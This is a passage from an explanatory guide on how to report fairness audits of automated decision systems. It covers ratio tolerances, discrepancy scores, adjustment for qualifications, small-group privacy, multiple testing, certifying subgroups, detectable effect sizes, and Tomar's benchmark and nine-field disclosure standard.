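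Aequitas' *Understanding Output*, the guide to an open-source audit toolkit, extends this arithmetic to other rates and adds an upper limit. The user chooses a tolerance τ, and the toolkit labels a group fair if

1 − τ ≤ ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − τ)

With τ at 20%, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.25. The upper limit catches groups with too many false positives, for example. Because the two limits are reciprocals, swapping the two groups can't change the result.

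Measuring the opposite outcome can still change the result, as with the Staples prices. In the guide's example, false positive rates of 95% for Black people and 90% for white people give a ratio of 1.06, well inside the band. The shares of people the system correctly clears, 5% and 10%, give a ratio of about 0.5.

A fixed ratio also allows a larger gap in percentage points when selection rates are high than when they are low. If a system selects everyone in the best-treated group, another group's rate can be 20 points lower and still pass. If it selects 2% of the best-treated group, a group selected at 1.5% fails, although the gap is only half a point. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* notes that a fixed limit on the difference treats a subgroup of ten people like one of 10,000. The same is true of a fixed limit on the ratio.

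Watkins and colleagues mainly object that programmers turned a rough screening rule for employment into a general definition of discrimination. The original rule has exceptions for small numbers and for smaller gaps that matter in practice, and courts give more weight to statistical significance. In 2019 OFCCP, the US Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, said it generally wanted evidence of practical as well as statistical significance before pursuing a case.

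The cut-off has spread anyway. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it as a general convention in fairness research, even as US agencies move to drop the guidelines it came from. One advantage of a cut-off is that an auditor who commits to it beforehand can't change it after seeing the results. But a report that gives a "pass" or "fail" should also give the two rates.

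### What the discrepancy score combines

The discrepancy score is useful for finding the worst-treated subgroup, but it is a poor way to describe one. Let s be the subgroup's population share, r its selection rate and p the overall selection rate. The subgroup then makes up sr/p of the people selected and s(1 − r)/(1 − p) of the people rejected. The score is the difference between these two shares:

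sr/p − s(1 − r)/(1 − p) = s[r(1 − p) − p(1 − r)] / (p(1 − p)) = s(r − p) / (p(1 − p))

Ignoring the sign, which shows only whether the subgroup does better or worse than average, this gives

score = s·|r − p| / (p(1 − p))

Women under 25 are 2.4% of the people the lender approved and 5.6% of those it rejected, so their score is 0.032. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.04 × 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.032.

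Because the formula multiplies the share by the gap, very different subgroups can get the same score. Each row below describes a possible subgroup of the 10,000 applicants:

| People | Population share | Approval rate | Gap from overall rate | Excess rejections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40% | 48% | 2 points | 80 | 0.032 |
| 400 | 4% | 30% | 20 points | 80 | 0.032 |
| 160 | 1.6% | 0% | 50 points | 80 | 0.032 |

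The excess is 80 in every row because, within one audit, the score is the excess measured against the overall rate, divided by a constant, here 2,500. A manager who saw only the score could not tell a slight disadvantage across 4,000 people from a system that rejects all 160 members of a small group. The second case suggests a faulty rule that someone should find and remove at once.

Readers also cannot compare scores across systems. A subgroup with a 4% share and a two-point gap scores 0.003 if the system selects half of all applicants, but 0.017 if it selects 5%. Němeček and colleagues also warn that the same subgroup can get very different values from their score and from Kearns's, which is s·|r − p| without the division.

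The share is worth including because a subgroup of one always looks extreme, with a selection rate of either 0% or 100%. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) makes the same argument about software that sorts people into clusters, where a single person can produce a large worst-case gap unless gaps are weighted by subgroup size.

In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), Foulds, Islam and colleagues object that weighting by group size plays down harm to minorities. In their example, a system gives a favourable result to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. Kearns's score for the minority is 0.175 if the minority is half the population, but 0.007 if it is 1%. Foulds and colleagues propose a measure based on the largest ratio between any two groups' rates of any outcome, which is 8 in this example whatever the minority's size.

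*Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) lets an auditor weight groups by size, give a few chosen groups equal weight, or count only groups above a minimum size. Whichever weighting the search uses, the entry should print the group's share and its gap separately, so that readers can apply their own priorities.

### Adjusting for qualifications

The lender might reply that the gap exists because young women have shorter credit histories. An auditor can check this by comparing young women with other applicants who have similar histories and reporting any remaining gap. In the Berkeley admissions figures, for example, the overall gap against women did not appear in comparisons within departments.

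Adjustment can also hide discrimination. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of *Griggs v Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which ruled out many of its Black employees. Suppose that 30% of Black employees and 60% of white employees had diplomas, and that the company promoted half of those with diplomas and nobody else. It would have promoted 15% of Black employees and 30% of white employees, but there would be no gap within either the group with diplomas or the group without. An audit that adjusted for diplomas would therefore find no gap, even though the diploma rule caused the whole disparity. The Court held the rule unlawful because it had little to do with doing the job.

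Jung and colleagues call this *included-variable bias*. The opposite mistake, *omitted-variable bias*, is leaving out a relevant factor, such as payment history, and seeing discrimination where there may be none. Adding every available factor reduces the risk of omitted-variable bias but increases the risk of included-variable bias.

Jung and colleagues' solution is to adjust only for how likely each person is to have the outcome that the decision is meant to predict. They applied it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011, using all the recorded information, including race, to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated chance, and the gap was substantially larger than in a standard regression that adjusted for every recorded factor. They also tested how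 much an unrecorded factor could change the result, and the gap appeared to remain even when that factor was fairly strong.

The method needs a clear and measurable goal, such as finding weapons in a search, and many hiring decisions lack one. If managers' biased ratings define a "good employee", adjusting for predicted ratings builds that bias into the adjusted gap. Foulds and colleagues object more broadly that differences in merit or risk often result from unfair treatment earlier in life, so adjusting for them may remove part of the gap that is unfair.

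Wang recommends giving both the raw and the adjusted gap where possible, and explaining what each means. Every entry should include the raw gap because it describes what happened to people. An adjusted gap is worth adding when the organisation offers a specific reason for the difference. The auditor should then name the factor adjusted for, give the evidence that it matters for the decision, and show how common it is in each group. In the diploma example, readers would see that the requirement excluded 70% of Black employees and 40% of white employees.

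### Small groups and privacy

Exact figures can expose the people they describe. If an entry states that a lender rejected all seven disabled women over 60 who applied, anyone who knows that a neighbour was one of them learns that she was rejected. The risk is higher when an audit covers every applicant rather than a sample, because a reader who knows that the neighbour applied can be sure she is in the data. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* calls knowing that someone is in the data "response knowledge".

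Public health agencies have long dealt with this problem, though they wrote their rules for health statistics, not audits. A January policy from the Illinois Department of Public Health (2025) forbids direct reporting of any count from 1 to 9. The department's September version advises staff to avoid such counts whenever possible but allows them where there is a public health need. The Oregon Public Health Division's *Guidelines for Reporting Small Numbers to Protect Confidentiality* (2015) bases the decision whether to report a figure mainly on the denominator, and advises against reporting any rate of 100% because it reveals everyone's result.

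New York City lets hiring auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. A percentage cut-off like this is a poor guide to privacy, because 2% of an audit of 100,000 applicants is 2,000 people.

Withholding one subgroup's figures is often not enough, because readers can recover them by subtracting the other subgroups from the total. The Data Quality Campaign (2017), a US group concerned with education data, notes that states therefore sometimes hide a second subgroup. Audit reports are especially vulnerable because their subgroups overlap. If the lender's auditor withheld women under 25 but published figures for all women (4,400 applicants, 1,960 approved) and for women aged 25 and over (4,000 and 1,840), a reader could work out that 120 of the 400 women under 25 were approved. Printing the discrepancy score instead of the rate would not help, because anyone who knew the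 subgroup's share and the overall rate could calculate the gap.

Oregon's guidelines recommend merging small groups before withholding any data. ATHN, a US network of clinics for blood disorders, does this openly, using a combined "Other" row and a footnote that lists what it contains. But merging can hide a disparity. For example, the combined approval rate for women under 25 and women aged 25 and over is 44.5%, even though the rate for one of the two groups is 30%.

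Another option is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to the published figures. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of systems that predict reoffending and health insurance coverage. Auditors could measure gaps between groups accurately from noisy tables of counts, but not when the noise was strong and the sample small. Noise distorts small samples more because an error of three people changes the approval rate of 400 young women by less than one point, but that of a group of 12 by 25 points. Zaccour and colleagues recommend telling auditors the sample size and the amount of noise, and readers of the report need the same information.

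This conflict is hard to avoid for small groups, because they have the most to lose from disclosure and an audit that leaves them out may miss the worst treatment. One compromise is to give a regulator the full figures and the public a shorter version. Oregon's guidelines similarly let local health departments receive small counts for their own areas.

The public version should still name each subgroup whose figures are withheld, unless the name would identify someone, and give the size below which figures are withheld and the reason for withholding them. The US National Cancer Institute (2022) distinguishes two reasons for caution with small numbers: they may be unreliable, and they may reveal who someone is. Readers need to know which reason applies, because a group whose figures are withheld only for privacy may have a clear result that the regulator can see. A note in the lender's report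 might read: "The six subgroups listed below had fewer than ten applicants each and 31 in total (0.3% of all applicants). We have withheld their figures to protect privacy. These subgroups are also too small for us to say whether the system treats them fairly. The regulator has the full figures."

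## How strong the statistical evidence is

An audit covers only some of the people a system will ever assess. Even if the lender's auditor has records of every applicant so far, who applied was partly a matter of chance, and next year's applicants will be different people. The gap in the records may therefore be larger or smaller than the gap the system would produce in the long run. Readers need to know how large that difference could be, which they cannot learn from a p-value alone.

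### What a bare p-value leaves out

The lender approved 46% of women aged 25 and over and 56% of men of the same age. Suppose the entry gives this ten-point gap with the note "p < 0.05". To interpret the note, readers need the *null hypothesis*, which is the claim about the true gap that the auditor tested. Usually the claim is that there is no gap. An auditor with a tolerance of five points would instead test whether the gap is five points or less. The same 9,000 applicants give very different p-values:

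| Null hypothesis about the gap against women | p-value |
|---|---|
| No gap | Less than one in a billion |
| At most 5 points | About one in a million |
| At most 8 points | 0.03 |
| At most 10 points | 0.5 |

A tiny p-value against the null hypothesis of "no gap" is not evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance. The report should state the null hypothesis and the tolerance in the same units as the gap.

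An audit report should also name the test, because different tests can give different results for small groups. Suppose a lender approves two of the ten people in a subgroup and half of a very large reference group. The Wald test, a common shortcut, estimates chance variation from the subgroup's own approval rate and gives a p-value of about 0.02. An exact calculation, which adds the probabilities of all results at least this extreme, gives 0.11. If the lender had rejected all ten, the Wald test would have estimated no chance variation in the subgroup.

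*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a study of how to train fairer models, measured this problem on census income data. It compared the Wald statistic with a likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better two separate rates fit the data than one shared rate. In a tenth of subgroups with fewer than ten high earners, the Wald statistic was at least about 40 times as large as the likelihood-ratio statistic.

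Most tests also assume that the records are independent. Wang gives the example of an auditor who writes ten prompt templates and repeats each 100 times with different names or groups. Treating the results as 1,000 independent records makes the evidence look stronger than it is, so the report should give the number of templates as well as records.

Readers can also underestimate the evidence for a difference if they check only whether two groups' confidence intervals overlap. If the lender had approved 34% of 400 young women and 41% of 600 young men, the 95% intervals would overlap, at about 29% to 39% and 37% to 45%. But the 95% interval for the gap itself would exclude zero, running from about 1 to 13 percentage points.

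### Testing many subgroups

An auditor who tests 100 subgroups of a perfectly fair system at a cut-off of 0.05 should expect about five false flags. Testing the 71 subgroups in the earlier race, sex and age example would produce three or four, and testing the 791 with region added would produce about 40. If the 71 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 97%. A result such as "women over 60, p = 0.03" is therefore fairly good evidence if the auditor tested only that subgroup, but almost no evidence if it was the lowest p-value among 791 subgroups.

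Audits often involve more tests than subgroups. An auditor who compares selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates for 71 subgroups runs 213 tests, and trying several score cut-offs or versions of the model multiplies that number. Wang recommends choosing the main comparisons before seeing the results and treating all others as exploratory.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 71 subgroups, the cut-off becomes 0.05 ÷ 71, or about 0.0007. This keeps the chance of any false flag in the whole audit to 5% or less, but it misses many real disparities.

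The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of flags that are false. The auditor chooses a rate q and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The limit for the p-value in position k is (k ÷ m) × q. The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then flags its subgroup and all those before it.

Here is the procedure for five made-up p-values, with q set at 5%:

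| Position | Subgroup | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women under 25 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Women over 60 | 0.021 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Men under 25 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Men over 60 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | Women aged 25 to 60 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No | No |

Men under 25 have the last p-value within its limit, so the auditor flags the first three subgroups. These include women over 60, although their p-value is slightly above its limit. The auditor would have flagged four subgroups with no correction, and only women under 25 with the Bonferroni correction.

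Whether a subgroup is flagged depends on what other subgroups the auditor tested. If the audit had included five more subgroups, all with p-values above 0.6, every limit in the table would halve and only women under 25 would still be flagged. A reader who doesn't know how many subgroups the auditor tested can't check any of the flags.

A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many audits. In any one audit, all three flags could be right or all three wrong. The flags also don't all have the same 5% chance of being false, because a p-value of 0.004 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.028. The report should therefore print each subgroup's p-value as well as the overall rate.

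### Flagging and clearing subgroups

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, combine these ideas in a framework that covers most kinds of disparity. They define the disparity of a subgroup G as

ε(G) = E[L | G] − θ

L is what the auditor measures for each person, E[L | G] is its average in the subgroup, and θ is the target, usually the average for everyone. Suppose L is 1 for each applicant the lender rejected and 0 for each one it approved. If the average is 0.70 for women under 25 and 0.50 for everyone, ε is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Because L counts rejections, a positive ε means worse treatment. To audit a false positive rate, the auditor restricts the data to people for whom the right answer was no. The auditor needs the system's outputs on data that the developer did not use for training, but does not need access to the system's code.

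To flag subgroups, the auditor tests the null hypothesis that ε(G) is no larger than a tolerance ε₀:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. Recalculate every subgroup's disparity, and repeat this several hundred times. This technique is the *bootstrap*.
2. From the variation across these samples, estimate each subgroup's standard error, s(G), which is the typical size of the error due to chance.
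3. Calculate p(G) = 1 − Φ((ε̂(G) − ε₀) ÷ s(G)), where ε̂(G) is the disparity in the audit data and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.
4. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

For example, if the lender rejected 28 of the 40 people in a subgroup, ε̂ would be 20 points and its standard error about 7.2 points. With a tolerance of five points, ε̂ would exceed the tolerance by 15 points, or about 2.1 standard errors (15 ÷ 7.2), giving a p-value of about 0.02.

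Cherian and Candès prove that the procedure limits the false discovery rate in large samples if the subgroups do not overlap, or if L is always 0 or 1. The second condition makes the method usable for intersectional audits, in which subgroups such as "women" and "women under 25" share members. The proof assumes that the auditor knows the target exactly, but auditors usually estimate it. In tests on census data with 89 subgroups and a limit of 10%, the actual false discovery rate never exceeded 4.5%, even when the target was estimated.

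Clearing a subgroup, which Cherian and Candès call certifying it, requires different evidence. A test may fail to flag a subgroup simply because it has too few people. The auditor must instead show that the disparity is below the tolerance, using an upper bound U(G) for each subgroup. In large samples, these bounds satisfy

P(ε(G) ≤ U(G) for every subgroup G) = 1 − α

With α at 5%, there is a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct at once. The auditor clears a subgroup if its bound is below the tolerance.

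The bounds also come from the bootstrap. In each new sample, the auditor calculates a scaled error for every subgroup and records only the largest. The value t that is at least as large as 95% of these recorded errors is then big enough to cover every subgroup together. The bound is

U(G) = ε̂(G) + t × ŝ(G) ÷ P(G)²

where P(G) is the subgroup's population share and ŝ(G) is a scaling factor. Without the scaling factor, the margin for a subgroup with a 4% share would be about 156 times the margin for one with a 50% share, which would make it useless. Cherian and Candès make ŝ(G) roughly proportional to P(G) to the power 1.5, which reduces the ratio to about 3.5, as in an ordinary confidence interval.

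These bounds can be slightly too narrow in small audits. In simulations, the bounds should have all held at once in 90% of trials. They did so in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 records, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600.

Flagging and clearing subgroups need different guarantees. A false flag may lead a company to spend money on an investigation or change a system that was working properly, but a false clearance can end scrutiny of a system that is treating people badly. Cherian and Candès therefore tolerate a small proportion of false flags but require a guarantee that covers all the clearances at once. If an auditor instead cleared 60 subgroups with a false discovery rate of 10%, about six could have disparities above the tolerance.

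### The COMPAS audit

Cherian and Candès tried the framework on COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica had analysed, using ProPublica's data on 6,781 defendants. They formed subgroups from combinations of race, sex and age. They then looked for subgroups whose false positive rate (the share of people labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend within two years) was more than five percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%.

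The flags were concentrated on people under 25. The procedure flagged nearly every subgroup in that age range, and among Black defendants it traced the disparity to the younger ones. An audit that compared only Black and white defendants would have missed this pattern.

Cherian and Candès flagged different subgroups when they tested the *positive predictive value*, the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend. Northpointe, the company that created COMPAS, had argued that this was the right measure. They found with 90% confidence that it was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, which supports Northpointe's claim that the label was no less accurate for Black defendants. But Cherian and Candès also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for values more than five points below average. Each of these subgroups contains the next,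 so the three flags may reflect a single problem.

The paper gives the number of subgroups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the smallest p-value is 0.0017 with 58 subgroups and 0.0021 with 48. The difference is unlikely to affect the broad finding about young defendants, but it could change whether a borderline subgroup is flagged.

### Empirical likelihood

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, keep the same definition of disparity but replace the bootstrap with a calculation based on weights. In the subgroup where the lender rejected 28 of 40 people (70%), an auditor might want to know whether the true rejection rate could be 55%. The method starts by weighting everyone equally, then multiplies each rejected person's weight by 0.79 and each approved person's by 1.5 to bring the weighted rejection rate down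 to 55%. The more the weights have to change, the stronger the evidence against 55%.

The test statistic is T = −2 Σ log(n·w_i), where n is the number of people, w_i is person i's new weight, and the weights sum to 1. In large samples T follows a chi-square distribution, so the auditor can look up the p-value instead of resampling the data. When the null hypothesis is "at most 55%", the auditor halves the p-value. Here T is 3.77 and the halved p-value is 0.026, which is slightly weaker evidence than the 0.02 from the earlier calculation.

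Tang and colleagues' empirical likelihood method improves on Cherian and Candès's bootstrap mainly in accuracy and speed. In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 records, its 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities in 94% to 95% of trials, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap without the scaling factor. With 4,000 records and ten groups, the simulation took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with empirical likelihood and about two seconds with a simplified version. But speed matters little for an audit of ordinary size, since Cherian and Candès's COMPAS audit took less than half a second.

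Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the data are compatible with zero disparity in every group. This is a serious weakness, because having less data makes a certificate easier to get. In Wang's example of 40 and 200 people, a rule like this would certify the system because the confidence interval includes zero, although it also includes a 26-point gap against group A. In an audit of half a million people, the same rule would deny a certificate over a gap of half a point. Cherian and Candès's rule avoids both problems by requiring the upper bound to be below a tolerance.

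Their guarantee for flags is also narrower, because they prove it only for subgroups that do not overlap. On COMPAS, they found that Black men under 25 were significantly more likely than average to get a high-risk label. This finding fits with Cherian and Candès's result, although the finding covers everyone with the label, not only those who did not reoffend.

### Subgroups found by search

Software that searches for the worst subgroup will find one that looks bad even if the system is fair. Suppose a lender approves exactly half of all applicants in the long run, whatever their characteristics, and an auditor compares 1,000 separate subgroups of 100 people each. By chance alone, the lowest approval rate will probably be about 34%. If the auditor tested that subgroup as if it were the only one, the p-value would be about 0.001. In a new sample of 100 people from the same subgroup, the lender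 would probably approve about 50.

Correcting for the number of tests works if the auditor can count them. A tree search makes the tests hard to count because it chooses each split after looking at the data. With the five billion possible subgroups in the census example, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below one in 100 billion.

The usual remedy is to split the data, as FairTest does. Cherian and Candès recommend using one part to find a short list of subgroups that can be described in words, for example with a decision tree. The auditor then calculates the p-values on the other part and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the short list.

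The auditor has to fix the conditions that define each subgroup before looking at the second part of the data, and every figure in the entry should come from that part. If one person has several records, they should all be in the same part. An auditor who changes the subgroups after seeing the test results needs new data to test them again.

Splitting the data in half makes standard errors about 1.4 times as large, so some real disparities in small subgroups will no longer be detectable. If the auditor can list all the subgroups in advance, they can use Cherian and Candès's simultaneous bounds instead. Because these bounds hold for every subgroup on the list, including the one that turns out to be worst, the auditor can use all the data.

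### The smallest gap an audit can detect

When an audit finds nothing, readers need to know what it could have found. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people with rates close to p, it is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84) × √( p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂ )

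The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power. The square root is the standard error of the gap.

Suppose a screening tool has a true positive rate of 0.8 and the reference group includes 1,000 people who have the disease. With 50 such people in the subgroup, the square root is 0.058, and multiplying it by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 16 points. The table gives the results for other numbers:

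| People with the disease in the subgroup | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 12 | 33 points |
| 50 | 16 points |
| 120 | 11 points |
| 500 | 6 points |
| 5,000 | 4 points |

The formula is only a rough guide for the smallest groups. Enlarging the subgroup eventually stops reducing the uncertainty, because some of it comes from the reference group of 1,000 people.

The table counts only people with the disease. In the earlier hospital example, 12 of 400 young women had it, so an auditor would need about 1,700 young women to get 50 cases. Testing many subgroups also makes gaps harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for 71 subgroups, the minimum detectable effect for 50 cases rises from 16 points to about 25. If the auditor flags only gaps that clearly exceed a five-point tolerance, the minimum rises by about another five points.

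*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tested how often an audit detects a known disparity. Its synthetic data had one very large reference group with a true positive rate of 85% and a series of small subgroups with a rate of 70%, so every small subgroup had a real gap of 15 points. The study ran the simulation ten times with six subgroups of each size, and counted how many gaps were significant at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests:

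| Planned number of people for whom yes was the right answer | Share of gaps detected |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 50 | 58% |
| 80 | 85% |
| 120 | 95% |

When a subgroup had five people, the audit missed a serious gap of 15 points more than nine times out of ten. This result is specific to a very large reference group, and detecting a smaller gap would require more people. A related simulation in the same study included ten subgroups with no gap, and in six of its ten runs the uncorrected test marked at least one of them as significant.

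The same study found a similar contrast in real datasets. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, it found significant gaps in true positive rates in an average of 27 of the 35 subgroups in the COMPAS data, but in only 0.3 of the 31 subgroups in the German credit data. The German subgroups had an average of only about 11 people whose correct label was positive, compared with about 35 for COMPAS, so the audit was much less likely to detect any real gap. The model trained on the German data may also have been fairer.

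### Three verdicts

A report that divides subgroups into "flagged" and "not flagged" puts those with good evidence of similar treatment in the same category as those with hardly any evidence. It needs three verdicts:

- **Flagged:** the test gives good evidence that the disparity exceeds the tolerance, after allowing for the number of subgroups.
- **Cleared:** the upper bound on the disparity is below the tolerance, and the bounds for all subgroups hold together.
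- **Unresolved:** the data support neither conclusion.

The table applies them to four made-up subgroups from an audit of 50, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The gap is how far each subgroup's rejection rate is above an average of 50%. The intervals use a Bonferroni correction so that all 50 hold simultaneously.

| People | Gap | Interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 point | −2 to 4 points | Cleared |
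| 400 | 20 points | 12 to 28 points | Flagged |
| 400 | 6 points | −2 to 14 points | Unresolved |
| 40 | 0 points | −26 to 26 points | Unresolved |

The smallest subgroup's rejection rate is exactly average, but the true gap could still be as large as 26 points. The six-point gap exceeds the tolerance, but chance could easily explain the excess. A real disparity can also fall within the tolerance, as the half-point gap across all the Staples customers does. "Cleared" therefore means that the disparity is acceptably small on the chosen measure, and the report should print the tolerance beside the verdict.

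*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a single score, the *significant excess*, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. If the interval runs from 21 to 31 points, the excess is 21. The score is useful for ranking flagged subgroups, but it is zero whenever the interval includes zero, whether the subgroup has 40 people or 4,000. The paper recommends publishing the raw gaps, intervals, counts and minimum detectable effects alongside the score, and treating any subgroup without a significant gap as unresolved. The last recommendation is too cautious for large subgroups, because the upper end of the interval can be low enough to rule out a large gap.

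The auditor can describe the method once, at the start of the report: "We tested 50 subgroups, all chosen before we saw the results, for rejection rates more than 5 points above average. We used one-sided bootstrap tests and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 10%. We cleared a subgroup only if the upper bound on its gap was below 5 points. The upper bounds hold for all 50 subgroups at once with 95% confidence." Each entry then needs only the gap, the interval, the p-value and the verdict, plus the minimum detectable effect if the subgroup is unresolved.

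When a verdict is unresolved, the report should also state what evidence would settle the question. The company may be able to collect more data or combine similar subgroups, though combining them could hide a disparity. For a group of five people, no statistical test is likely to help. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends looking instead at how the system makes its decisions, which features it uses, how a protected attribute could affect the outcome, and what the organisation's records show about its practice.

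## Benchmark experiments on reports that leave information out

The auditor of a real system seldom knows the true disparities, so it is hard to tell when an incomplete report has misled its readers. On a benchmark, a researcher can hide information or plant a disparity, then check whether the audit still leads to the right conclusion. Tomar hid protected labels such as race and sex in US census data to study what an audit must report when demographic data is incomplete. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) planted disparities in synthetic patient records.

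### Comparing an audit with a rerun of itself

In Tomar's audits, the auditor trains five candidate models for each of four tasks, such as predicting a person's income or employment, and recommends the fairest. One model has no correction, and the other four each use a different one. Reweighing gives some training records more weight, to balance groups and outcomes. Feature mixing, the subject of an earlier paper by Tomar, adds synthetic records blended from real ones, and protected-group mixing is a version that relies on the protected labels. Threshold optimisation gives each group its own cut-off score so that the groups' error rates match.

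Which model is fairest depends on the criterion. Tomar used four criteria, including the smallest gap in selection rates and the highest accuracy for the worst-off group. The benchmark has 560 combinations of task, test data and random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices). For each combination, Tomar ran the audit once with every label and ten times with some or all of the labels hidden. Across the four criteria, this gave 22,400 comparisons, and the recommendation changed in 37.3% of them.

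Tomar also reran the complete audit with a different seed, and the recommendation changed in 53.8% of those comparisons even though no labels were missing. A reader who saw only the earlier figure would probably attribute it to the missing labels.

| Labels the auditor kept | Recommendation changed, labels hidden at random | Recommendation changed, labels hidden more often in some groups |
|---|---|---|
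| 80% | 20.1% | – |
| 50% | 29.5% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| None | 60.2% | – |
| All, rerun with a new seed | 53.8% | – |

The rerun baseline is lenient because a new seed also draws a different sample of records, whereas the audits with hidden labels used the same sample as the complete audit. Tomar acknowledges that a rerun on the same records might give a lower baseline, which some of the other rates could exceed. The recommendations were unstable even without hidden labels, but that doesn't make hiding labels harmless. Many of the changes were between nearly equal options. When Tomar counted only cases in which both audits preferred their choice by at least one percentage point, the overall rate of changes fell from 37.3% to 18.1%.

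Only the audits with no labels exceeded the baseline, which Tomar attributes to the list of candidates. Without labels, reweighing and protected-group mixing produce exactly the plain model, and an alphabetical tie-break then always picks the plain model. Counting the three identical models as one candidate lowers the rate from 60.2% to 43.7%.

That correction is debatable. When the auditor has the labels, a reweighed model can differ from the plain one, so losing the labels removes a real option. Tomar also compares the corrected rate with an uncorrected baseline. In a separate check with only three candidates, hiding every label changed 62.9% of recommendations, compared with 39.8% for reruns.

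### When closing a gap makes everyone worse off

Suppose a lender approves 90% of the men who would repay a loan and 70% of the women who would. It could close the gap by *levelling down*, which here means approving only 70% of those men without helping any women.

Threshold optimisation did something similar in Tomar's benchmark. It narrowed the gap in error rates between subgroups defined by both race and sex by an average of 8.7 points, far more than any other candidate. It also narrowed a gap by race or sex alone in 15,147 cases, but in 94.2% of these the figures for the intersectional subgroups got worse, nearly always because the lowest subgroup accuracy had fallen.

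A report that gave only this result would suggest that the fix had shifted harm onto a minority. But average accuracy fell by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-off subgroup. Some of that loss occurred because the method aims to maximise *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-off subgroup.

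Most auditors would have rejected these models anyway. Only 256 cases met Tomar's accuracy limit, and the subgroup figures got worse in 61.7% of them. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 53.5% to 70.1%, which includes the 55.0% Tomar found by simply retraining the plain model.

### How often the worst-off subgroup changes

Tomar also checked whether threshold optimisation changed which subgroup was worst off. Among the cases where the lowest subgroup accuracy fell, the worst-off subgroup differed from the plain model's 73.4% of the time. When Tomar trained the plain model twice with different seeds, the worst-off subgroup changed 58.4% of the time. The 15-point difference is too large to attribute to chance, and Tomar considers it the only effect that remained after comparison with a baseline.

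The 58.4% matters more for audit reports in general, because it means that an auditor who named the worst-off subgroup would more often than not have named a different one after a rerun. Small subgroups are a likely reason. The typical worst-off subgroup in the threshold cases had 134 people in the test data. If the model is right about 75% of them, the 95% interval is about seven percentage points either way, so the ranking of subgroups with similar accuracy can easily change.

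An auditor who cannot retrain the system can still resample its records with the bootstrap and count how often each subgroup comes out worst. The finding that women under 25 had the lowest approval rate is much stronger if it holds in 940 of 1,000 resamples than if it holds in 310.

### The Audit Disclosure Standard

Tomar turned these misreadings into a list of nine things a report should state:

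| Field | What to state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidates | Every fix the auditor could have recommended, including near-identical ones | Readers mistake a change in the list of options for a real effect |
| 2. Selection rule | The criterion, accuracy limit and tie-break | Readers take the recommendation as best by any standard |
| 3. Identical candidates | Which candidates make the same predictions | Readers mistake a new name for a new model |
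| 4. Rerun baseline | How often the result changes when the auditor reruns the audit with all labels | Readers blame missing labels for ordinary variation |
| 5. Label availability | The share of records with labels, and the number without | Readers have to take the auditor's word for how complete the data is |
| 6. Pattern of missing labels | Whether labels are missing at random or mainly from certain groups | Readers assume that every group lost labels equally |
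| 7. Intersectional gaps | The gaps for combinations of attributes, beside those for each attribute | An improvement by race or sex hides a worse result for a combination |
| 8. Worst-off group's accuracy | The lowest accuracy of any group, beside the population's | Readers mistake a general loss for harm to one group |
| 9. Identity of the worst-off group | Which subgroup it is, and how often it changes | Readers treat a shifting result as a stable one |

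Tomar knows of no existing standard that includes fields 3, 4 or 9. Fields 5, 7 and 8 largely repeat what New York City already requires of hiring audits. The fields add little work, because the auditor needs only one rerun for the baseline and a record of how labels went missing, and already has the information for the rest.

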